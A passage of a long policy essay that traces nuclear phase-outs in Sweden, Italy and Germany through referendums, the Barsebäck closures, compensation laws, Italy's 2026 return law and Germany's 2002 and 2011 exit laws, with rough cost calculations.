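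Palme presented Line 2 as a separate policy. He wrote that it was the only option with a plan for phasing out nuclear power, and that its supporters had published a document setting out the necessary measures in five-year periods up to 2010. He distrusted the Moderates on energy and disagreed with them about who should own the reactors. He also claimed that their leader, Gösta Bohman, had accepted Line 2's position on ownership in negotiations the previous autumn but later attacked it.

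Later events give some support to the campaigners' suspicion that the differences between Lines 1 and 2 mattered little. All Our Yesterdays points out that the long-term result looked most like Line 1, the least popular option. Ownership of the plants changed little, and the state did not tax hydropower profits heavily. Folkkampanjen adds that direct electric heating spread rapidly in new homes, although Line 2 voters had backed a ban on it. This does not prove that Palme designed Line 2 as a trick, because politicians often neglect promises they meant when they made them.

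### How the 2010 date lapsed

In June 1980 parliament decided that Sweden would have no more than twelve reactors and would close the last of them by 2010. It chose 2010 because experts estimated that a reactor had an economic life of 25 years, and the last two, Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, were due to start in 1985. Both started that year, so all twelve went into operation.

In 1980 it therefore seemed that keeping the promise would cost reactor owners very little, since a reactor was expected to be worn out after 25 years. That estimate was much too low. After extensive modernisation, the remaining Swedish reactors are now equipped to run for 60 years, and the owners of several have begun preparing for longer. By 2010 the youngest had more than half their working lives ahead of them. As the reactors' expected lives grew longer, keeping the promise meant giving up far more.

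The government also had no law allowing it to carry out the decision. A justice ministry memorandum of 1988 found that the state could withdraw a reactor's licence only for serious or repeated breaches of the rules. To close a safe, well-run reactor, the government would need either a new law or the owner's agreement. Parliament did not pass such a law until 1997, seventeen years after the referendum.

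Chernobyl briefly strengthened the promise. In 1988 parliament decided to close one reactor at Barsebäck in 1995 and one at Ringhals in 1996, and the environment and energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, called the decision "irrevocable". In 1990 her party, the Social Democrats, changed its energy policy, and in 1991 it agreed with two other parties to drop both dates.

In 1997 the Social Democrats, the Centre Party and the Left Party agreed to drop the 2010 date. Their deal provided for closing both Barsebäck reactors but set no year for closing the country's last reactor. The government said this would leave enough time to change the energy system. Folkkampanjen had complained that politicians were taking no practical steps towards the closures. Palme had warned in 1980 that a phase-out would require hundreds or thousands of difficult decisions over many years. Few of these decisions had been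 made by 1997, and electricity use had grown.

### Barsebäck: two working reactors closed by order

The Barsebäck plant, on the Öresund strait between Sweden and Denmark, had two 600-megawatt reactors that began supplying electricity in 1975 and 1977. Days after the referendum, CIA analysts guessed that opponents might target this plant first because so many people lived nearby.

The 1997 law allowed the government to end the right to run a reactor and entitled the owner to compensation. In February 1998 the government ordered the first reactor to close by the end of June. The owner went to court and won a delay, but in June 1999 the Supreme Administrative Court upheld the order. The reactor stopped on 30 November 1999.

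The second reactor took much longer to close, because parliament had required its electricity to be replaced first, through new production and lower consumption. The government found in 2000 and again in 2001 that Sweden had not met this condition. It ordered the closure in December 2004. More than 300 people and organisations, including the local municipality, appealed without success, and the reactor stopped on 31 May 2005.

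Barsebäck is the clearest case in Sweden of politicians giving up something valuable. Both reactors worked, and the owner was willing to go to court to keep running them. But parliament would not let the second reactor close until it believed it had a substitute. This fits the view that a society gives up a technology more easily when it has a substitute, though the first reactor closed without such a strict condition.

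Under an agreement of November 1999, the state compensated Barsebäck's owner for the loss of its two reactors partly with a share of Ringhals, a plant with several reactors, which had belonged to Vattenfall. The owner's successor still holds 29.6 percent of Ringhals. Compensating the owner this way made little sense if the Ringhals reactors were also going to close soon.

The 1997 law also required courts to assume that a reactor could run for 40 years, whereas the 1988 memorandum had proposed compensating owners only for closure within the first 25. If the government had closed Forsmark 3 in 2010, as parliament had once promised, the owner could have sought compensation for up to 15 years of lost operation.

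Critics still object to the closures on climate grounds. Broman (2026), in *En rödgrön röst bäddar för fortsatt elkris*, a column for the free-market think tank Timbro, cites an estimate that the two reactors could have prevented another 287 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in other countries. By a rough calculation, the pair would have produced about 8.4 million megawatt-hours a year if they ran 80 percent of the time, and a coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour. To prevent 287 million tonnes, both reactors would therefore have had to run until they were about 60 years old, with all of their output replacing coal power. That becomes less likely as European countries burn less coal, so the true figure is probably lower, though still large.

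Swedes turned in favour of nuclear power while Barsebäck was closing. In 1999, 26 percent supported it and 50 percent opposed it. By 2005, 50 percent supported it and 33 percent opposed it. The compensation inquiry attributes the change to the phase-out having finally begun, but concern about climate change was also growing in those years. In the inquiry's most recent figures, 52 percent want to use nuclear power and 32 percent want to phase it out. Austrian opinion had moved the other way, possibly because Austrians never had a working reactor to lose, while Swedes had relied on theirs for decades.

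### Permission to build, and four more closures

In February 2009 the four centre-right parties in government, including the Centre Party, agreed to allow new reactors at the existing sites, up to a total of ten. Ten reactors remained after Barsebäck closed, so owners could replace old ones but not add to them. Parliament made the change and repealed the phase-out law in 2010, the year by which Sweden was supposed to have ended nuclear power. Companies could then start planning replacement reactors. In 2016 the Social Democrats and the Greens, then in government, agreed with opposition parties to leave the rule in place.

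No company built a reactor under it. By the end of 2020, the owners had closed two reactors at Oskarshamn and two at Ringhals on commercial grounds, without any order from the state. But Regeringen's *Ersättning vid avveckling av kärnkraftsreaktorer till följd av politiska beslut* (2025), the government's instructions to the compensation inquiry, attributes later closures partly to political decisions that had made nuclear power less profitable. It does not name those decisions or estimate how much they mattered, so it does not show whether the reactors would have stayed open if politicians had been more supportive of nuclear power.

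Of the original twelve reactors, two closed because the government ordered it and four because their owners decided to. The other six produced 28.8 percent of Sweden's electricity in 2024, more than any other source except hydropower.

The centre-right parties that took office in 2022 went further. They removed the limit on the number of reactors from January 2024, and in June 2026 parliament opened more of the coast to nuclear plants, according to *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026), a report by parliament's industry committee (Näringsutskottet). The government wants new reactors with the capacity of at least two large ones by 2035, and perhaps ten by 2045.

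The first project belongs to Videberg Kraft, which plans three small modular reactors from Rolls-Royce SMR on the Värö peninsula, next to Ringhals. Factories can largely build this type of reactor in series. Despite the name, each will be close to the size of a Barsebäck reactor, and the three will have a combined capacity of about 1,500 megawatts. The first should start in the mid-2030s.

In June 2026 the government decided to take a 60 percent stake in Videberg Kraft, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026). The shares will cost up to 1.8 billion kronor (190 million dollars), and the state may put in up to 34.3 billion more during construction if the other owners also pay their part. Vattenfall, which owned 80 percent, will keep 20, and a group of large industrial companies will hold the rest. The state will also lend the company money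 and guarantee the price of its electricity. The European Commission still has to approve the aid and will probably decide in late 2027. Sweden has reversed its policy but has not yet started building.

In August 2026, before the September election, the Centre Party, the Greens and the Left Party all opposed the government's support system for new reactors. Broman warned that they would outvote the Social Democrats in any left-wing coalition and block the system. The Social Democrats won the most votes but failed to form a government. On 29 November the Centre Party changed sides and agreed to join the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals in a coalition under the sitting prime minister, Ulf Kristersson. The four parties agreed that "the planned expansion of new nuclear power will continue" (Cunnane 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*). Two of them, the Centre Party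 and the Christian Democrats, had campaigned in 1980 to close every reactor within ten years.

### How an old phase-out makes new reactors more expensive

Swedish nuclear policy has changed so often that investors in a reactor have reason to expect another change. The government starts from this problem in its October 2025 instructions to the compensation inquiry. Parties have changed their minds about nuclear power, which may have contributed to investors' view of it as risky. When parliament repealed the phase-out law in 2010, it removed both the government's power to close reactors and the owners' right to compensation under that law. A future parliament could pass a new law without promising to compensate owners. The risk is greatest for new reactors because their upfront costs are high.

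An example shows how this raises the price of electricity. An investor who wants a return of 7 percent a year over forty years needs about 75 million kronor a year, after running costs, for each billion invested. Suppose the investor also sees a 1 percent chance every year that politicians will close the plant without compensation, which comes to about one chance in three over the forty years. The investor now needs about 85 million a year for the same billion:

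75 million × 1.13 ≈ 85 million kronor a year

The plant has to earn 13 percent more because of something that may never happen. The inquiry assumed the 1 percent and did not try to measure the real figure. But the example shows how a phase-out can keep costing money after politicians have abandoned it.

In its interim report of June 2026, the inquiry proposed a law under which the state would compensate companies if political decisions stopped their new reactors before routine operation began. A company would qualify once it had applied for its nuclear and environmental permits, even if it had not yet received them. It could claim compensation in three parts:

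1. What it had spent on the project, plus later costs caused by the closure, but not anything it had paid for with state loans or other support.
2. A reasonable return on its own capital for the time that the money was tied up.
3. An estimate of the profit from twenty years of routine operation, but only if the reactor had already begun trial operation.

The first two parts would leave the company as well off as if it had invested its money elsewhere. The third would come closer to giving it the profit it had expected from the reactor. The government also asked the inquiry to consider decisions that do not ban a reactor but still lead to its permanent closure. It did not want to compensate owners for every measure that lowers their profits, because that could stop a future government from changing the rules of the electricity market or supporting other energy sources. Deciding which measures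 call for compensation would be difficult, as the closures at Oskarshamn and Ringhals show.

Compensation would move the political risk from investors to taxpayers, who would pay if a later parliament changed its mind. Political risk is also not the only obstacle to building reactors. Broman blames it for ruining the chance of building them on market terms, but Videberg Kraft is also getting cheap loans and a guaranteed price. These protect it against high financing costs and low electricity prices rather than against closure.

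The inquiry delivered its final report on 3 December 2026, according to the government offices' announcement (Regeringskansliet, *Utredning föreslår statlig ersättning om kärnkraftsreaktorer avvecklas på grund av politiska beslut*, 2026). The report again proposes that the state should pay when political decisions close reactors. Parliament has yet to vote on the proposal, and it could later repeal such a law, as it did the last one. While the law was in force, voters could still stop a reactor, but they would have to compensate its owners. The owners of Zwentendorf got nothing. Under the Swedish interim proposal, they could have recovered their own spending and a return on their capital. They could not have claimed twenty years of lost profit, because their reactor never reached trial operation.

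## Italy 1987 and 2011: two votes against nuclear power, and the 2026 law to return

Italians voted against nuclear power in November 1987 and again in June 2011, but neither vote closed a reactor. In 1987 they repealed provisions that helped the state build nuclear plants, and over the next three years governments shut the existing plants. In 2011 they stopped a programme that was still at the planning stage. In September 2026, after 36 years without a working reactor, parliament passed a law to prepare for new ones.

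### A programme in trouble before Chernobyl

In the mid-1960s Italy was the world's third-largest producer of nuclear electricity, after Britain and the United States, according to Banca d'Italia's *Disegno di Legge A. C. 2669* (2026), the central bank's evidence to parliament on the new law. Plants at Latina, Garigliano and Trino Vercellese started up in 1963 and 1964. The state nationalised the electricity industry in 1962 and created ENEL, which took over the plants from the companies that had begun them. Oil was cheap, and ENEL built only one more, an 860-megawatt reactor at Caorso in the north, which began supplying electricity in 1978.

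After the oil shock, the government planned to build twenty nuclear plants within eight to ten years. By one estimate this would have cost more than 7 billion euros a year in 2010 prices, but the state gave ENEL and the whole energy plan less than 1.5 billion a year. A nuclear plant also cost about twice as much as a fossil-fuel plant of the same size, according to Labbate's *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano* (2025), a history that draws on the papers of ministers and party leaders. Local authorities refused to accept the nuclear plants, and ENEL kept building oil-fired stations while it waited for permits.

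In January 1983 parliament tried to bypass the local authorities with a law that allowed a committee of ministers, the CIPE, to choose a site if regions and municipalities did not choose one in time. The law also made ENEL pay municipalities that hosted nuclear or coal plants. In March 1986 the government adopted another plan for more reactors, and a month later the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

The largest nuclear plant under construction was at Montalto di Castro, on the coast north-west of Rome, where ENEL had begun building two 982-megawatt reactors in 1982. The Garigliano plant closed that year, leaving three working plants. These supplied 4.6 percent of the electricity Italy produced in 1986, compared with 25 percent in West Germany and 70 percent in France. Italians therefore had little nuclear power to lose when they voted, though their government had planned much more.

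### Three technical questions

In 1981 the Constitutional Court (Corte costituzionale) refused opponents of nuclear power a referendum because it thought that repealing the laws in question would break Italy's commitments under the Euratom Treaty, which promotes nuclear energy in Europe. In 1987 it admitted three narrower questions. As the court later explained in *Judgment No. 28 of 2011*, these concerned domestic matters, such as which public body chose a site. None of them mentioned closing a plant or giving up nuclear power.

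| What voters could repeal in 1987 | For repeal |
|---|---|
| The CIPE's power to choose a site when local authorities had not | 80.57% |
| Payments to municipalities and regions that hosted nuclear or coal plants | 79.71% |
| ENEL's right to help build and run nuclear plants abroad | 71.86% |

Turnout was just over 65 percent, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* (2026).

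The first two repeals made new plants much harder to build. A municipality opposed to a reactor could now delay it, and ENEL could no longer offer the municipality the payments. But owners could keep running existing plants. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) accurately described the result as a vote against expanding nuclear power.

### Why the parties went further than the ballot

At first the government tried to keep a small nuclear sector. The industry minister, Adolfo Battaglia, belonged to the Republicans, one of only two parties in the coalition that had not turned against nuclear power. He played down the result in public and appointed a committee of experts, most of whom seemed to favour reactors. He told them that the government would suspend plans for further plants, but that Italy would continue to produce some nuclear electricity and do research. On 18 December 1987 the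 government won a confidence vote on this policy.

The policy lasted less than three months because the government depended on the Socialists. The historian Wilko Graf von Hardenberg, in a 2011 article for the Environment & Society Portal, describes the Socialists and the opposition Communists as traditionally pro-nuclear parties that changed sides after Chernobyl. In his view, most parties stopped weighing the risks and benefits of nuclear power and sought immediate political gain.

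The Socialists changed their position less suddenly. Labbate shows that they abstained on the nuclear part of the energy plan in 1977, and that prominent members proposed a three-year moratorium in 1979. But in 1985 the government led by the Socialist leader, Bettino Craxi, promised to speed up the country's energy plans. Even after Chernobyl, the party wanted only a moratorium of a few years. Before the referendum, it said the questions were about safety, not a yes or no to nuclear power.

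After the vote, few politicians in the large parties would defend the reactors. The referendum had divided the Communists, but their environment spokesman, Giovanni Berlinguer, demanded an energy plan that respected what he called Italians' evident decision to move beyond nuclear power. The Christian Democrats, the largest party, had feared losing votes and told their supporters to follow their consciences. The day after the polls closed, the Greens asked for an immediate halt to all nuclear activity.

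The government had promised to decide by 31 January 1988 whether to convert the Montalto di Castro nuclear plant to gas, but let the date pass to avoid a fight with the Socialists, who were part of the coalition. On 10 March it decided to restart construction. The Socialists protested, and the prime minister, Giovanni Goria, resigned the next day. His successor, Ciriaco De Mita, kept the same coalition and the same industry minister, Adolfo Battaglia. In June the final report by Battaglia's experts still called nuclear power "indispensable", but De Mita's energy plan abandoned it.

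Latina had already closed in December 1987, and in July 1990 ministers decided to close Caorso and Trino for good.

Labbate concludes that the exit was purely political and that the government had at least one other option, since voters had not been able to ask for a complete exit. The events of that winter support him. But his sources include the papers of Battaglia, who had fought to keep the reactors, and he clearly thinks Italy made a mistake. Politicians also had reasonable grounds for treating the result as a verdict on nuclear power. The court's 1981 ruling had made it hard to ask a more direct question, and about four in five voters had voted to remove the state's main means of getting plants built.

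Italian politicians, like Austria's, went further than the referendum required, while Sweden's did not do all they had promised. The Italian government depended on a party that was willing to bring it down over a reactor.

### What the exit cost

Latina and Trino were small and more than twenty years old, while Caorso was larger and had started up only twelve years before it closed. The greatest loss was Montalto di Castro, which was nearly complete when the government had it converted into a conventional power station. Labbate gives the extra cost of the conversion as about five billion lire, but this is probably a slip, since 2.6 million euros is far too little for a plant of this size. ENEL also finished a 40-megawatt prototype reactor at Latina in 1988, sixteen years after ordering it, and never ran it.

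Within days of the referendum, ENEL asked who would repay it 6,550 billion lire if Italy gave up nuclear power. That is about 3.4 billion euros at the rate Italy later used to convert the lira to the euro.

Italians also pay a charge on their electricity bills to dismantle the old plants. Most of this spending would have been needed anyway, because every reactor must eventually be dismantled. But Caorso in particular had far fewer years than planned to earn the money for it.

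A later pro-nuclear government put the cost of the decision at 50 billion euros. One way to test this figure is to assume that Latina, Trino, Caorso and the two reactors at Montalto, with a combined capacity of about 3,240 megawatts, had all run 80 percent of the time for twenty years after the vote. This assumption is generous, because Latina and Trino were old and the Montalto reactors were unfinished.

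3,240 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.80 × 20 years ≈ 454 million megawatt-hours

50 billion euros ÷ 454 million megawatt-hours ≈ 110 euros per megawatt-hour

A loss of 50 billion euros is implausible, because each megawatt-hour from another source would have had to cost 110 euros more than running the reactors. In the comparison that NucNet reported in 2020, gas-fired electricity cost at most about 80 dollars per megawatt-hour in total. At a margin of 20 euros per megawatt-hour, as in the earlier example of a 700-megawatt reactor, the loss is about 9 billion euros. At 50 euros, it is about 23 billion. ENEL's 3.4 billion should not be added to these sums, because the plants' earnings would have repaid the money spent on them.

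The government could have reached 50 billion by including reactors that ENEL had planned but not built, such as the six of 1,000 megawatts each in the 1981 energy plan. But much of what those reactors earned would have gone toward the cost of building them. The figure might also include the effect of expensive electricity on the rest of the economy, which is much harder to estimate. My calculation leaves out that effect, as well as the harm from the carbon dioxide and smoke of the plants that replaced the reactors. Chicco Testa, a leader of the 1987 campaign who later chaired ENEL and now supports nuclear power, gave a vaguer estimate that is easier to defend, "many billions" of euros, in il Giornale's *Il referendum ci è costato miliardi. Ora l'Italia avrà più sovranità energetica* (2026).

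### Gas, imports and reactors abroad

De Mita's government expected coal and gas to replace oil and nuclear power. By 2000 it wanted coal to supply 16 percent of the country's energy, up from 10, and gas 28 percent, up from 21. It also wanted to import a smaller share of Italy's electricity. Gas did become the main substitute, and in 2024 it produced 44 percent of Italy's electricity, but coal produced only 2 percent. Imports, mostly from Switzerland and France, reached a record that year and covered about 20 percent of consumption.

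Italy still uses nuclear electricity, which it imports. The World Nuclear Association attributes 5 percent of Italian consumption to foreign reactors, slightly more than the share that Italy's own reactors supplied in 1986. The energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, implied a larger share in an interview reported in Sky TG24's *Pichetto Fratin* (2026). He said that Italy gets 15 to 20 percent of its energy from abroad, mainly from French nuclear plants. If the association's figure is right, only about a quarter of the imports are nuclear.

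ENEL went back to nuclear power abroad. After the third question in the 1987 referendum, it had to give up its foreign nuclear projects, though it kept its one-third share in Superphénix, an experimental French reactor, until 1998. A 2004 law allowed joint ventures with foreign companies again. ENEL then bought two-thirds of Slovakia's main electricity producer, which had four reactors, and later took control of the Spanish company Endesa, which part-owns most of Spain's reactors.

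The World Nuclear Association blames the exit for major costs to the whole economy and points to Italy's high electricity prices. In late 2023 Italian households paid 25.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, over 4 cents more than in France. Dependence on gas makes electricity expensive when gas is expensive, but the three reactors working in 1986 supplied too little to change that, and even with Montalto the effect would have been limited. Banca d'Italia also calculates that energy made up only 43 percent of the price households paid in 2024. The rest went on networks, taxes and other charges, including subsidies for renewable energy. A much larger nuclear programme might have lowered prices, but Italy had been failing to build one since 1975.

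### The 2008 plan and the court's ruling

In May 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's new government promised to start building reactors within five years. It wanted nuclear power to supply a quarter of Italy's electricity by 2030. ENEL and the French state company EDF set up a joint firm to study at least four reactors of 1,650 megawatts each, and planned to start the first in 2020. They expected its electricity to be about 30 percent cheaper than what Italians were then using.

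Antonio Di Pietro, who led the opposition party Italy of Values, organised a petition for a referendum to repeal the laws behind the plan. The Constitutional Court admitted the referendum on 12 January 2011, two months before the Fukushima accident.

The judges first considered the Euratom Treaty, which had been the reason for rejecting the 1981 request. This time they ruled that a referendum was inadmissible only if repeal would break a specific international obligation. The treaty encouraged nuclear power but did not oblige any country to build reactors or keep them running, and European Union law let each country choose its own energy sources.

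The judges also had to decide whether the question was clear enough for a Yes or No. The petitioners wanted to strike out passages from four laws and decrees, in some places only a few words, so that the rules on radioactive waste and closed plants would remain. The court accepted this because all the passages served one purpose, to make new nuclear plants possible. Italians could therefore vote much more directly than in 1987 on whether to allow new reactors.

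### The vote of June 2011

After Fukushima the government tried to avoid the vote. In late March it announced a moratorium of at least a year, and it then changed the law to suspend the programme without ruling out a return to it. If the provisions that the petitioners wanted to repeal no longer existed, there might be nothing left to vote on. On 1 June, less than two weeks before the referendum, the Court of Cassation ruled that it should go ahead. Voters received a question reworded to reflect the changes.

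The government could still hope for a low turnout, because no Italian referendum since 1995 had drawn the required majority of the electorate. According to the antinuclear group WISE, the government encouraged people to go to the beach, and broadcasters hardly mentioned the vote. Campaigners called out to passers-by in streets and cafés and hung flags from balconies.

Turnout was 54.79 percent. About 25.6 million people, or 94.05 percent of those who cast a valid vote, chose repeal. The referendum would have been valid even if everyone who voted No had stayed at home. Berlusconi conceded before the count was over, saying that Italy would probably have to say goodbye to nuclear power stations.

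Italians were less united than the 94 percent result suggests, because people who wanted reactors had good reason not to vote. Some of those who did vote turned out for reasons other than nuclear power. The other questions that day included the privatisation of water services and a law that helped Berlusconi avoid appearing in court, and many people saw the whole ballot as a vote on him. Fukushima must have raised the turnout too, but nobody can say by how much.

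Italians gave up much less in 2011 than Austrians had in 1978, because ENEL had not yet started building. The plan might also have lost money. ENEL and EDF wanted to use the EPR, a large French reactor design, and ENEL already had a 12.5 percent share in one under construction at Flamanville in Normandy. When the estimated cost of that reactor reached 8.5 billion euros in December 2012, ENEL withdrew and got its 613 million euros back. The reactor eventually cost about 13.2 billion, more than three times the original estimate, and was finished 11 years late.

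The 2011 vote shows that voters can stop a programme that a government and a country's largest electricity company both want, but it is much weaker evidence that they will give up something profitable.

### What the 2026 law permits

Italian support for nuclear power has since grown. In a late 2024 SWG poll, 48 percent supported building plants in Italy and 24 percent were opposed. A June 2026 survey found that about 55 percent supported new types of reactor, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

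Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government introduced its nuclear bill in October 2025. The lower house passed it in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, as World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) reports. The Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51, with seven abstentions.

The 2026 law is an enabling law, in which parliament gives the government twelve months to write the detailed rules by decree. The decrees will cover reactor licensing, safety standards, radioactive waste and the choice of sites. They can also cover the production and reprocessing of nuclear fuel, according to *Ritorno al nucleare* (Limoncelli, 2026). The law does not authorise anyone to build a reactor, and Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its old reactors.

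The government mainly wants small modular reactors, but as Banca d'Italia pointed out in February, the bill did not explicitly exclude large conventional plants. It also allowed the state to subsidise reactors but gave no estimate of the cost. When the bill reached the Senate, parliament still had no updated technical report on its finances, according to the briefing *A.S. 1924 Delega al Governo in materia di energia nucleare sostenibile* (2026).

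Industry estimates for one small reactor of 300 megawatts range from 3 to 6 billion euros, or 10 to 20 million per megawatt, compared with about 8 million per megawatt for Flamanville after all its overruns. Michele Governatori, an adviser at the Italian energy think tank ECCO, welcomed the new rules but expects them to show how few private investors are interested. The opposition politician Angelo Bonelli objected that such expensive plants would do nothing about today's high bills (Vinciguerra, 2026, *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum*).

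Ministers made their case for the bill in the report that accompanied it, Camera dei deputati's *Delega al Governo in materia di energia nucleare sostenibile* (2025). They want to cut emissions and depend less on foreign suppliers, and they expect Italians to need much more electricity, citing the large amounts of energy that data centres and AI systems require. They add that the big companies investing in AI are turning to nuclear power themselves because it is low-carbon and available around the clock. Demand from AI is therefore part of the case for reversing a decision that some people cite as a precedent for stopping AI.

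The government also warns that France's reactors are ageing and that countries which now export electricity may need more of it themselves. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already shown the risk of depending on imported fuel. Italians gave up reactors when they could buy gas and foreign electricity instead, and their politicians reconsidered when these began to look less reliable. As at Barsebäck, the availability of a substitute mattered, although Italian policy has changed slowly.

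### Whether Italians will vote again

The two referendums only repealed existing laws, so they do not prevent parliament from allowing reactors. But in a 2012 case about local public services, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament may not simply restore what voters have repealed unless the political situation or the facts have changed. The government argues that modern reactors are not comparable with the ones Italians rejected. It can also point to the fifteen years since the last vote, several changes of government and the war in Ukraine. Opponents could still challenge the decrees if these closely resemble the rules voters repealed in 2011.

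Some opponents want a third referendum. Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, a former environment minister, called for one on the fifteenth anniversary of the 2011 vote, according to Italpress' *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare"* (2026). Pichetto Fratin said in June that he did not fear a referendum. In July he said he did not expect one and called the idea absurd, according to QdS's *Nucleare, Pichetto* (2026).

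QuiFinanza's *Il ritorno del nucleare avverrà anche senza referendum* (2026) suggests that a vote is more likely after the government has issued its decrees. Opponents could then try to repeal specific rules for building reactors. To force a vote, they would need the signatures of 500,000 voters or a request from five regional councils. Three regions, Sardinia, Tuscany and Umbria, gave negative opinions on the bill in 2025.

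Turnout would probably be the opponents' biggest problem, because supporters of nuclear power could again stay at home. Opponents overcame this in 2011, but they did so three months after a major accident, and the ballot also let people vote against an unpopular prime minister.

Even without a referendum, Italy will not have a reactor soon. The government expects the first plants to start in 2033 or 2034, according to Euronews' *Italia, ok definitivo al nucleare* (2026), while Testa thinks ten to twelve years is more realistic. On the government's timetable, Italy will have gone at least 43 years without a working reactor. A company must first find a site, and local opposition was already delaying Italian reactors ten years before Chernobyl.

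## Germany 1975 to 2026: closure without a referendum, and what it cost

Germany gave up far more nuclear power than Austria, Sweden or Italy without holding a referendum. In early 2011 it had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Eight closed for good that year, and the last three closed in April 2023. The German constitution provides for almost no national referendums, so opponents of nuclear power relied on site occupations, lawsuits, state elections and eventually a party of their own.

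### From Wyhl to the Greens

Clean Energy Wire, a news service on German energy policy, traces the movement to the protests at Wyhl, a village near the French border in the state of Baden-Württemberg. Local farmers and winegrowers feared that steam from the planned nuclear plant's cooling towers would harm their vines. Opponents occupied the site en masse in February 1975 and held it for most of the year. The state's premier, Hans Filbinger, warned that without the plant the lights would start going out by the end of the decade.

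The courts gave the protesters time. A court in Freiburg halted construction in 1975 and cancelled the building permit in 1977 because the design did not protect against a bursting reactor vessel. A higher court overturned that ruling in 1982, but by then demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected. The state government soon announced that it could do without the plant for the time being, and the plant was never built.

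Protesters had less success at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, where about 100,000 people demonstrated in 1981 and the reactor opened five years later. But Germany also built a reactor that never ran, as Austria had at Zwentendorf. Engineers finished the prototype breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, in 1985, at a cost of about 7 billion marks (3.6 billion euros). The state government, led by the Social Democrats (SPD), refused the last permit, and the federal government gave up the project in 1991. As a prototype, Kalkar would probably never have earned much.

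Opponents also protested against the handling of used fuel. Companies were building a plant to reprocess it at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and in the protests there people on both sides died and hundreds were injured, according to DW's *Germany's love-hate relationship with nuclear*. Construction stopped in 1989, and the companies sent the fuel to France and Britain instead, so reprocessing was displaced abroad. Because this was also cheaper, both cost and protest worked against the plant.

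The Greens, founded in 1980, made an exit from nuclear energy one of their main demands and entered the national parliament in 1983. The SPD had governed during much of the building programme, but in August 1986, in opposition and four months after Chernobyl, it resolved to give up nuclear power within ten years. This made a majority for closure possible, although the two parties did not win an election until 1998. Germany's last new reactor started up in 1989, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*. After reunification in 1990, the authorities closed five Soviet-designed reactors at Greifswald in the former East Germany and never started a sixth that was already finished.

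### A limit on output, agreed with the owners

The SPD and the Greens formed a government in 1998 and promised to change the law to end nuclear power. The 19 reactors then operating had unlimited licences with strong legal guarantees. Withdrawing the licences risked huge compensation claims, so the government negotiated with the companies. During the talks the Greens threatened to shorten the licences without compensation if the companies would not agree, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*.

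The two sides reached an agreement in June 2000, and parliament wrote it into law in April 2002. The law banned new commercial reactors and capped the total electricity each existing reactor could produce from 1 January 2000 onward. A reactor had to close once it had used up its allowance. The allowances added up to 2,623 terawatt-hours, enough for roughly fifteen more years on average at the reactors' output of about 170 terawatt-hours a year.

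Owners could transfer allowances between reactors, normally from older ones to newer ones. Suppose a company has an old 700-megawatt reactor with 10 terawatt-hours left and a newer 1,400-megawatt reactor with 98 terawatt-hours left. If both run 80 percent of the time, the old one can operate for about two more years and the newer one for ten. If the company closes the old reactor at once and transfers its allowance, the newer one can run for eleven. The company sells the same amount of electricity but saves about two years of staffing and maintenance costs at the old plant.

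The method suited both sides. The government got a definite end to nuclear power and an incentive for owners to close the oldest plants first. The companies got a promise that they could run the rest undisturbed. They had asked for an average reactor life of 35 years and got 32. According to the World Nuclear Association, the compromise "saved face for the government" and secured the plants' operation for many years. As in Sweden, the deal seemed to sacrifice little, partly because people underestimated how long reactors would last.

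The law set no final date for closure. An idle reactor used none of its allowance, so an owner who hoped for a friendlier government could run it less and wait for the next election. Two small reactors, Stade and Obrigheim, closed in 2003 and 2005, leaving 17.

### Fukushima and the 2011 law

A government friendlier to nuclear power took office in 2009, when Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats formed a coalition with the Free Democrats. In December 2010 a new law extended the reactors' operating lives by an average of twelve years, though the government still called nuclear power a "bridging technology" that would give way to renewable energy. The companies also had to pay a new tax of 145 euros per gram of nuclear fuel. They later said in court that they had accepted the tax only in return for the extra years, according to Fox Business' *German high court rules tax on nuclear fuel unconstitutional*.

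The extension had been in force for three months at the time of the Fukushima accident. Within four days Merkel suspended it and announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service. On 24 March the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, had privately told industrialists that the approaching state elections were behind the decision. Brüderle said the minutes of the meeting were wrong.

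The most important of those elections took place three days later in Baden-Württemberg, the state where the Wyhl protests had begun. The Christian Democrats had governed it since 1953. Their premier, Stefan Mappus, had loudly supported the extension, and his government had just bought 45 percent of EnBW, the company that ran the state's reactors. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24 percent and, with the SPD's support, took over the state government. If Merkel had hoped the moratorium would save the state for her party, it failed. But the defeat showed her how many votes the party might lose in other elections if she returned to the extension.

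Merkel asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of technical experts, examined the plants and found them generally robust, though some older ones had little protection against a plane crash. An Ethics Commission of 17 people, including scientists, politicians and church leaders, considered whether Germany should accept the risk at all and recommended an exit within ten years. The government had already chosen a political course, and neither report could probably have changed it. On 30 June parliament voted for the exit by 513 to 79.

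The 2011 law cancelled the extension and, for the first time, set a date by which each reactor had to close. The eight that had stopped in March never restarted, and the other nine were to close between 2015 and the end of 2022. *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*, published by the Green-affiliated Heinrich Böll Foundation, gives 2022 as the deadline already set in 2000. The 2002 law did not contain that date, though its allowances were expected to run out at roughly that time. Merkel therefore ended nuclear power only a little earlier than the 2002 law would have, but she took away the roughly twelve years per reactor that her own law of December 2010 had added.

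Fukushima alone does not explain this, since Britain and France kept their reactors after the accident. In Germany, the accident followed 36 years of protest, and two large opposition parties already wanted to close the plants. A closure law had also been in force until a few months earlier, so Merkel could return to an earlier exit plan instead of devising a new one.

### Fifteen more weeks in a gas crisis

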